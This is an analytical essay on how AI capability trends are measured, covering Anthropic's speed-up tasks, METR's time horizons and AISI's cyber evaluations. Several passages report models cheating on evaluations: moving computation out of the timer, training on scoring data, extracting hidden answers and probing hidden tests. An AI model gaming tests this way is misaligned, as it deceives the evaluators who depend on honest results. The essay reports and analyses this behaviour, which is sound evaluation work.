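The choice of scaffold changes when progress appears to happen. With the standard scaffold, the best speed-up fell from 252× to 190×, then jumped to 399× with Mythos Preview. If the experimental scaffold's score is used instead, the jump comes one model earlier and Mythos Preview shows a slight decline. Anthropic labels its kernel results as coming from the standard scaffold. That scaffold is the right choice for a trend, though it may understate what each model can do.

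Most of the published scores, including the kernel results, are the best of 30 attempts. A best score rises with the spread of the results as well as with their average. Suppose two models average 200× and their results are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 25× for one and 50× for the other. Their best attempts will typically be about 250× and 300×. The less consistent model would reach the 40-hour mark without being better on average. Anthropic reports the average score for the training task, which avoids this problem.

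While preparing the April results, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can work with at one time, measured in short pieces of words) even when they could handle a million. It reran Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores. The forecasting error fell from 5.86 to 5.80, but the other published values stayed the same, including 20.96 for the robot and 65.83% for the compiler. A rerun would be unlikely to reproduce those values exactly. Anthropic may have kept the old scores wherever the rerun brought no improvement, but it does not explain why they are unchanged.

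Cheating is harder to correct for. Mythos Preview used two tricks that Anthropic had not seen before in these tasks. In the training task, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured little more than the time taken to look up the answer. In the forecasting task, it found the data used for scoring and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the runs that failed validation, and people checked every top-scoring run.

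Excluding such runs was clearly better than counting them, but it can still distort the average. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts and cheats in the six where it gets stuck. The other 24 average 50×, and those six would have averaged 10× without cheating. The published average would be 50×, but the model would have averaged 42× across all 30 attempts if it had not cheated. Anthropic does not say how many runs it excluded, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is.

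Earlier models had broken the rules too. Anthropic dropped two versions of the kernel task because its scaffold, which repeatedly prompted models to do more, often led them to use forbidden optimisations that the grader accepted. The scores then measured both skill and willingness to ignore instructions. This is calibration drift because, although the questions had not changed, the meaning of a high score depended on whether the model had followed the instructions.

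In July, Anthropic added a harder training task that starts from already optimised reference code and uses a neutral prompt. A pre-release version of Opus 5 scored 68.54× on the easy task and 14.19× on the hard one. Most of that drop may be due to the starting point. If the new starting code is the expert solution, which already runs four times as fast as the original, 14.19× amounts to about 57× overall, not far below the easy-task score. Mythos 5 scored 69.61× on the easy task and 8.36× on the hard one, which amounts to about 33× overall on the same assumption. Opus 5 is 70% ahead of Mythos 5 on the hard task, although the two are nearly level on the easy one.

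Anthropic equates a fourfold gain with 4 to 8 hours of human work on both tasks. This is surprising, since the second fourfold gain should be harder to find than the first. The hard task probably needs its own human baseline.

### From about 3 times to about 52 times

*When AI builds itself* made the training task the best-known part of the suite. In that essay, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3× in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. It compares these results with the human estimate for 4× and concludes that Claude has become superhuman at one part of research, optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment.

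Anthropic warns in a footnote that the factor depends heavily on the starting code and isn't a real-world training speed-up. It recommends the like-for-like comparison instead, which is a sound but limited defence. Mythos Preview's programs run roughly 17 times as fast as Opus 4's on the same task. A better harness and the excluded runs may each account for some of the increase. But even if such changes had doubled the score, as the experimental scaffold did on the kernel task, the models themselves would still account for about an eightfold gain. The result is strong evidence that Claude models became much better at speeding up small, well-specified programs.

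The comparison with people is weaker. The models far exceed what a researcher achieves in a working day, but the comparison includes no result for a researcher who works for a week. On the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that a person reaches 4× after one hour and 200× after eight, so an early result can be a poor guide to a person's final one. "Superhuman" may still describe the models' speed, since few people could reach 52× as quickly as a model. To show that the models find better solutions than people can, Anthropic would need results from people given more time.

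Two endpoints also don't show whether progress sped up. The system cards provide some of the scores in between, and the table adds Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. The months are approximate.

| Period | Average speed-up | Points gained per month | Months to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to November 2025 | 3× to 16.5× | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 16.5× to 34× | 7.0 | 2.4 |
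| February to April 2026 | 34× to 51.9× | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| April to June 2026 | 51.9× to 69.6× | 8.9 | 4.7 |

Progress accelerated until April and then held steady when measured in points, but it was steady and then slowed when measured by doubling time. The slowdown may come from the hardware rather than the models, because a processor can run a given program only so fast, and the best solutions may be approaching that limit.

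The choice of task also matters. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of secondary notes, Opus 4's best kernel speed-up was 72.65×. Mythos Preview's 399× is 5.5 times that, while the result on the training task rose 17-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because one task is scored by best result and the other by average, but an essay that used the kernel task would have reported much slower growth.

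Finally, 52× is the speedup of a small program, and its effect on AI development depends on how much of the work such programs make up. Anthropic makes a similar point in the essay with Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit its overall pace. If such code takes up a tenth of a project's running time, making it 10 times as fast makes the whole project 1.10 times as fast, and making it 52 times as fast raises that to only 1.11.

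## METR's time horizon: progress measured against human working time

Anthropic matched only a few scores on its research tasks to hours of human work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, built a scale from such hours. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

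*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR designed the measure to track change, although it took some of the tasks from benchmarks with other purposes. A trend in hours is easy to understand, but it is only as reliable as the human working times used to calculate it.

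### From tasks to hours

The first version of the test had 170 tasks. METR took 97 of them from HCAST, its collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts at machine-learning research. It wrote the other 66, called SWAA, for this test. These take a person between one and 30 seconds, so the test can also measure models from before 2023. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster.

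METR then timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Models attempt each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. It resembles the IRT formula, except that METR does not estimate a task's difficulty from the test-takers' results. It uses the logarithm of the human time instead:

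success = logistic(k − b × log₂ t)

Here *t* is the human time in minutes, and *k* and *b* are fitted separately for each model. The probability of success is 50% when the expression in brackets is zero, so the horizon is the time at which log₂ *t* = *k*/*b*.

For a model with k = 3.6 and b = 0.6, k/b is 6, so the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The logistic function reaches 80% when the expression in brackets is 1.386, so log₂ *t* is (3.6 − 1.386)/0.6, or 3.69, and the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes. That is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

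Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the original paper, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, and the line gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The slope is more certain than any single model's horizon because all the models take the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every horizon together and barely changes the slope.

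A smooth curve can fit poorly to a model's results on tasks near its horizon. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, and these failures pulled the curve down. The post also notes that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long.

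### Whose hours

If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. An error factor that grows with task length is more serious, because it affects the horizons of strong models more than those of weak ones and so changes the doubling time.

The choice of people seems to affect mainly the level of the time horizon. METR's professionals have about five years of experience on average, but they don't know the code when they start a task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted but were lower than the maintainers' times predicted. A one-hour horizon therefore describes work that a capable person new to the code could do in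 an hour.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench with estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who already knew the codebase a little. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Compared with the time METR's contractors needed, the estimates were especially low for the easiest repairs, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the rise to the stronger ones too steep. Kwa and colleagues think this may explain the difference. If so, the choice of human baseline roughly doubled the apparent speed of progress.

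Counting only successful attempts probably has the opposite effect. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR records the geometric mean of the two successes, 2.4 hours. If the third attempt counted as at least eight hours, the mean would be at least 3.6 hours. In a METR post on the method's limits (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but agrees that including failures would increase the estimated task lengths. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 on the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out failures therefore probably lowers the estimated length of long tasks more than that of short ones, which would make METR's trend too slow.

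Many tasks have no usable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, report that this is the case for 29% of the tasks in the larger suite METR adopted in 2026. These estimates are especially common for the longest tasks, which determine the horizons of the latest models. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

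These estimates can be far off. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version. METR (2026) found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time.

Even random errors in individual tasks' estimated times can make the longest estimates too high. If most of a suite's hard tasks take about eight hours, but random errors put some at four hours and others at 16, many tasks in the 16-hour group will actually be eight-hour tasks. A model that solves half of that group will appear to have a 16-hour horizon. METR thinks the estimated times for its longest tasks are mostly too high for this reason.

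If the lengths of the long tasks are overestimated by a factor of 1.5, the horizons that depend on them are too long by log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 of a doubling. At a doubling time of four months, this adds 2.3 months of apparent progress. For example, if the measured horizon rises from 2 hours to 16 hours in a year, it has doubled three times, or once every four months. If the 16 hours should have been 10.7, there were only 2.4 doublings, or one about every five months.

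The same error has little effect on the long-run trend. The time horizon doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at 12 hours in early 2026. Losing 0.58 of a doubling changes the average rate by 4%. Kwa makes this argument, and he also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that errors in the long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

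METR tried to estimate the size of the error by adding more noise to the task lengths, watching how the horizons changed, and extrapolating backwards to no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a factor of about 1.6. The correction had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it would flatten only the recent part of the curve. But the correction is very uncertain. For the leading models, METR says it cannot rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

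### New tasks for old models

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 tasks, added 73 and changed 53 others, including 26 whose human times it revised. The suite grew to 228 tasks, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the test to different software, then measured 14 models again. The table gives the 50% horizons, in minutes, for six of them.

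| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

For Opus 4.5, this is a rise from 289 to 320 minutes, which is small compared with the uncertainty, since the new version's interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The added long tasks made that interval much narrower than the previous one, which ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

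The changes matter more together than individually because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes the measured growth faster. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, released 29 months later, the horizon grew 26-fold on the first suite, doubling every 6.2 months, and 61-fold on the second, doubling every 4.9 months.

METR in effect ran a small bridge study to separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. It gave the old tasks to five models on both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old system, and the other three showed no significant difference. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons on both systems. The tasks therefore account for most of the revision, apart from random variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule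 for selecting them.

The estimated speed of progress depends on the suite and on the year in which the trend starts. These are the doubling times in days:

| Start of trend | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because both lines use the old values for the earliest models, which METR did not retest. The differences down the columns are large. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year with a doubling time of 196 days, 6.9-fold with 131 days, and 17-fold with 89 days.

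Dividing the 2019 figure by the 2024 figure gives a slope ratio of 1.8 on the first suite and 2.2 on version 1.1. Only version 1.1 would have triggered a safety rule that responded to a doubling of the pace. Both ratios understate the change a little, because the period since 2019 includes the recent models. Both show that progress became faster, but neither is precise enough to settle whether the pace doubled.

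METR changed the numbers again on 3 March, this time because of a mistake in its statistics. The fitting program had penalised steep curves, so every model's curve came out too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so its horizon came out too long, while weak models' horizons came out too short. METR (2026) explains that removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or 1.3 months of progress at the four-month rate.

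The same note reports tests of other reasonable choices. One test counts every Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, although the model occasionally failed them. This change shortens the horizon from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply, so it reaches 50% sooner. Because the horizon can fall when results improve, it is a poor guide to small differences between models.

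Another test left out the tasks that METR had made public. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at other optimisation tasks of this kind. METR's explanation is that a handful of tasks can change a horizon substantially. Using only the private tasks and applying the noise correction would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure.

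Most of METR's alternative statistical models lower the latest 50% horizons and change earlier ones less. The new estimates usually stay inside the published intervals, so none of the alternatives shows that a published figure is wrong. But the intervals are meant to cover error in either direction, and these corrections are mostly downward. The choice of statistical model is therefore more likely to overstate the recent acceleration than to understate it.

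### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They used item response theory to estimate the tasks' difficulty while fitting a curve that relates difficulty to human time, which could bend anywhere as long as difficulty never fell as human time increased.

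The difficulty of tasks for these models rose fairly steadily with human working time over most of the range but was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for the models than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

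The flat stretch can create apparent progress. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of human time normally adds 1 unit of difficulty, but the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a unit. A model with a 2-minute horizon that improves by half a unit would then reach a 30-minute horizon, almost four doublings. The same improvement would raise a one-hour horizon to only 85 minutes.

The flat stretch may also explain why version 1.1 changed the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions so much. Both horizons lie in or near the region where a small change in measured ability produces a large change in minutes. The November version's horizon was 57% longer than the March version's on the first suite, but the two were almost equal on the second.

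Nguyen and Fithian checked whether their more flexible statistical models were just fitting noise. They repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families (groups of similar tasks), fitted the models to the rest, and predicted results on the families left out. Their point estimates were better than those of a strong version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their estimates for these models fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The methods give nearly the same curves for the strongest AI models.

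The re-analysis weakens the case that equal distances on METR's chart always represent equal progress in human working time. This is a particular problem for claims of acceleration that use the GPT-4 era as their baseline, because the horizons of models from that era are the hardest to interpret.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, and their own ability estimates also show rapid improvement. Those estimates don't depend on converting difficulty into minutes, yet they follow METR's chart almost exactly. After Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted the ability scale to fit, it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's log horizons. METR's curve may therefore track ability on these tasks well even where it measures human time poorly. Stretching and shifting the scale doesn't change the ratio between two slopes, so if the slope of METR's log horizons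 increases, the slope of the ability estimates should increase by about the same proportion.

Both curves come from the same models' results on the same tasks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that the tasks represent real work, that a single number can describe a model's ability, and that the human times are meaningful. They warn that nobody knows how difficulty relates to human time beyond 30 hours, where the suite ends. There could be another flat stretch, which a model could cross with little real improvement.

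### The ceiling, and what to do about cheating

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Version 1.1 has no task over 30 hours, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates were already imprecise before then. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

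Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

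The horizon then depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the difference due to the choice of rule equals about a year and a half of progress.

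The reason is that the cheating affected tasks near the top of the scale. For example, a model might make ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three involve cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts the cheating as failure, 57% if it leaves those attempts out, and 70% if it counts them as successes. The horizon is below 16 hours at 40%, but above 16 hours at 57% or 70%. Once it is above 16 hours, there are no harder, lengthier tasks to bring the curve down, so the estimate can reach days or weeks.

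None of the rules measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as doing the work. Leaving the attempts out can inflate the result, as with Anthropic's research tasks, and here it also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR's standard rule is the most sensible for a claim about useful work. But if newer models cheat more, the rule will lower their horizons more than those of older models, and progress will look slower than it is. Better detection of cheating would have the same effect, because undetected cheating in earlier models would still count as success.

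METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models on software and research tasks. This is reasonable for a decision about one model, but the judgement cannot serve as evidence that the trend continued, because it partly assumes that it did. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

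METR responded to the ceiling on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

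That is about 110 days, compared with 89 days for the trend since 2024 on version 1.1. The difference is not good evidence of a slowdown, because the January revision changed the doubling time by a similar amount without any change in the models. The human times also become harder to check as the tasks get longer. Timing three people on a week-long task takes three weeks of skilled work if they all succeed, and more if any of them fail.

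### Clean tasks, the 50% bar and other kinds of work

Critics most often object that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are so contrived that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit the resources a model can use. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

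METR accepts most of this description, and its paper lists the same differences from real work. To test how much some of them matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as novelty or a changing environment. At a given length, models did worse on messier tasks. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is good evidence against the claim that progress is confined to the tidiest tasks. It is weaker evidence about work that no program can score, because even the messiest tasks in the suite are scored automatically. METR reports that in follow-up work, models did substantially worse when it judged their results as a whole than when it scored them automatically.

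The November update begins to cover this area. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often argued for more realistic tests, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results. The results matter for automated AI research, which involves choosing what to study as well as doing the work. But one round of tests measures models' judgement at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

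Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Naam finds that the tasks models manage in that work are much shorter than the chart implies. The 80% success horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. These data are closer to criterion evidence than anything in METR's suite, and they are evidence against reading a horizon of days as the ability to do days of a researcher's job. However, their trend may understate progress because staff choose which tasks to hand over. If they choose harder ones as the models improve, measured success will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

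Critics have objected to the 50% threshold since the chart first appeared. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks but found it strange to judge a system by how long humans take on problems it gets right half the time. Kwa agrees that a horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can safely delegate tasks of that length, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. METR's main defence is that the trend is similar at a stricter threshold. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

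This defence is weaker than it appears, because METR reads both horizons off each model's fitted curve. If every curve were equally steep, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two would have to double at the same rate. METR lets the steepness vary between models, but Kwa acknowledges that the two estimates are not fully independent. Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. METR expects a similar trend at 99% but has no data to show it.

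For some dangers, a 50% success rate may be more than enough, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success. But retrying helps less than that rate suggests, because a model often gets the same result each time it attempts a task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts at the same task had the same result every time. A 50% horizon therefore reflects the share of tasks a model can do at least as much as its chance of success on any one of them.

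Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to see and operate a computer screen. Despite these differences, METR found that horizons grew roughly exponentially in other fields too. In some fields, human time hardly predicts whether a model will succeed, so a horizon means little there. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding and a broad range of economically relevant tasks as examples.

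METR's suite consists mainly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute calculates separate horizons for cyber work. The general horizon is most relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. Even for that question, Kwa says, converting the horizon into a research speed-up would require records of how much time people spend instructing a model, waiting for it, checking its output and redoing what it gets wrong. Doubling the horizon does not halve that time, because when a model fails less often on harder tasks, the remaining failures may take longer to fix.

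## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: a trend across changing tasks and budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, has applied METR's time-horizon method to attacks on computer systems. A rising horizon on these tasks is more direct evidence of a specific danger than a rising horizon on METR's general software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute estimated the horizon's doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

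The fall from 8 months to 4.7 could mean that models were improving faster, that AISI had fitted its curve to a different period, or that the test had changed.

### Cyber tasks measured in expert hours

AISI calculates its horizons from its "narrow suite" of tasks. Each task is self-contained and requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks follow the format of capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants prove success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty in the suite, from tasks for someone with a technical background but little security experience to tasks for specialists with at least ten years in the field. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

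AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. It then finds a model's 80% horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. METR's headline figure uses a 50% success rate, which gives a longer horizon. Using 80% lets AISI measure stronger models before their horizons exceed the longest tasks in the suite.

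AISI stops every attempt after 2.5 million tokens. It set this limit low so that results from different dates would be comparable. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an attempt to apply the method before AISI did. That attempt used five existing benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. All its longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, and its human times relied heavily on AI assistance. AISI's timings are better, but its narrow tasks still cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs.

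### Why the estimated doubling time fell

AISI fitted the February estimate to models released since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. It does not say which period the November estimate covered, and the choice of period can change the result. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, in which the cyber horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 but every 5.7 months from 2024. The longer doubling time is 1.7 times the shorter one, the same ratio as between AISI's two estimates. A later starting date could therefore explain the entire drop in AISI's estimated doubling time. Progress would still have sped up, but around the arrival of reasoning models rather than between November 2025 and February 2026.

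If instead both of AISI's estimates started in November 2024 and the test stayed the same, the horizon doubled 1.5 times by November 2025, at one doubling every 8 months, and 3.2 times by February 2026, at one every 4.7 months. The other 1.7 doublings would have had to happen in three months, or about one every seven or eight weeks. This calculation is approximate because a fitted curve doesn't follow its endpoints this closely, but the winter's new models would still have had to be extraordinary. No single new model produced the change, since AISI found that the February doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

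The test may also have changed. AISI gives the 2.5-million-token limit for the February estimate but no limit for the November one, and it doesn't say whether both estimates used the same tasks. AISI could separate the three explanations by applying the February method to the models it had in November, then adding the newer models.

| Estimate | Models since | Months to double |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 8 |
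| AISI, February 2026 | Late 2024 | 4.7 |
| Lyptus Research | 2019 | 9.8 |
| Lyptus Research | 2024 | 5.7 |
| METR's software tasks at 80%, as calculated by AISI | Late 2024 | 4.2 |

A doubling time of four to six months since 2024 has fairly good support, although the three groups use similar methods and many of the same models. The evidence that the pace nearly doubled over one winter is poor.

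AISI is sure that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend but unsure by how much. If the best model of September 2025 had an 80% horizon of one hour, several times that of Sonnet 4.5, doubling every 4.7 months would have brought the horizon to 2.8 hours by April 2026. Yet Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit.

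Six tasks are too few to determine the new horizon. Repeated attempts at one task usually end the same way, so extra attempts add little information. A model that can solve 80% of tasks of this length would solve all six of a randomly chosen set 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The results on the long tasks are therefore consistent with a horizon of about eight hours or a much longer one. AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks, and says it is unclear whether the two models' results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

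### The token limit as part of the test

A model attacks a system by trying something, reading the result and trying again, and each round uses tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI, let models continue for much longer than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

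Suppose each doubling of the token budget adds 4 percentage points to a model's success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is 4.3 doublings, which adds about 17 points. A model that solved half of all one-hour tasks would then solve 67%. On the example curve in the section on METR, with a slope of 0.6, this lengthens the time horizon by 1.2 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the larger budget alone would look like more than five months of progress.

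*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI researchers, examines how ten models performed on 71 of AISI's isolated tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The budget mattered much less on some other tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. A budget correction derived from one benchmark may therefore be wrong for another.

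Keeping the limit at 2.5 million tokens removes the most obvious distortion, but the trend then shows only what models can do within that limit. Newer models make better use of long attempts, so a low limit leaves out more of their ability than of older models', and the trend understates progress. Newer models also need fewer tokens for the cyber tasks they can solve, so some of the rise at 2.5 million tokens may come from tasks that older models could have solved with a higher limit.

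For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at a wide range of matched budgets, with the same rules on tools, feedback and repeated attempts. Few published scores can be compared this way. They reviewed 61 sources, including benchmark papers, company reports and leaderboards, and 42 gave no token limit.

Equal token limits also don't mean equal costs. In *How good is Mythos?*, the analyst pointestimate calculates that GPT-5.5 is four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, so a comparison at equal cost would favour GPT-5.5. Cost is probably the better basis for judging what an attacker could afford. AISI's attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so even a poorly funded attacker could get a far longer horizon from the same model than the one measured at 2.5 million tokens.

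### Simulated networks

Solving isolated challenges doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete many dependent steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, centres on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

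AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports the first completion of The Last Ones. In May, AISI added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones completed | Average steps (of 32) | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | Never |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 | Never |
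| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated | Never |

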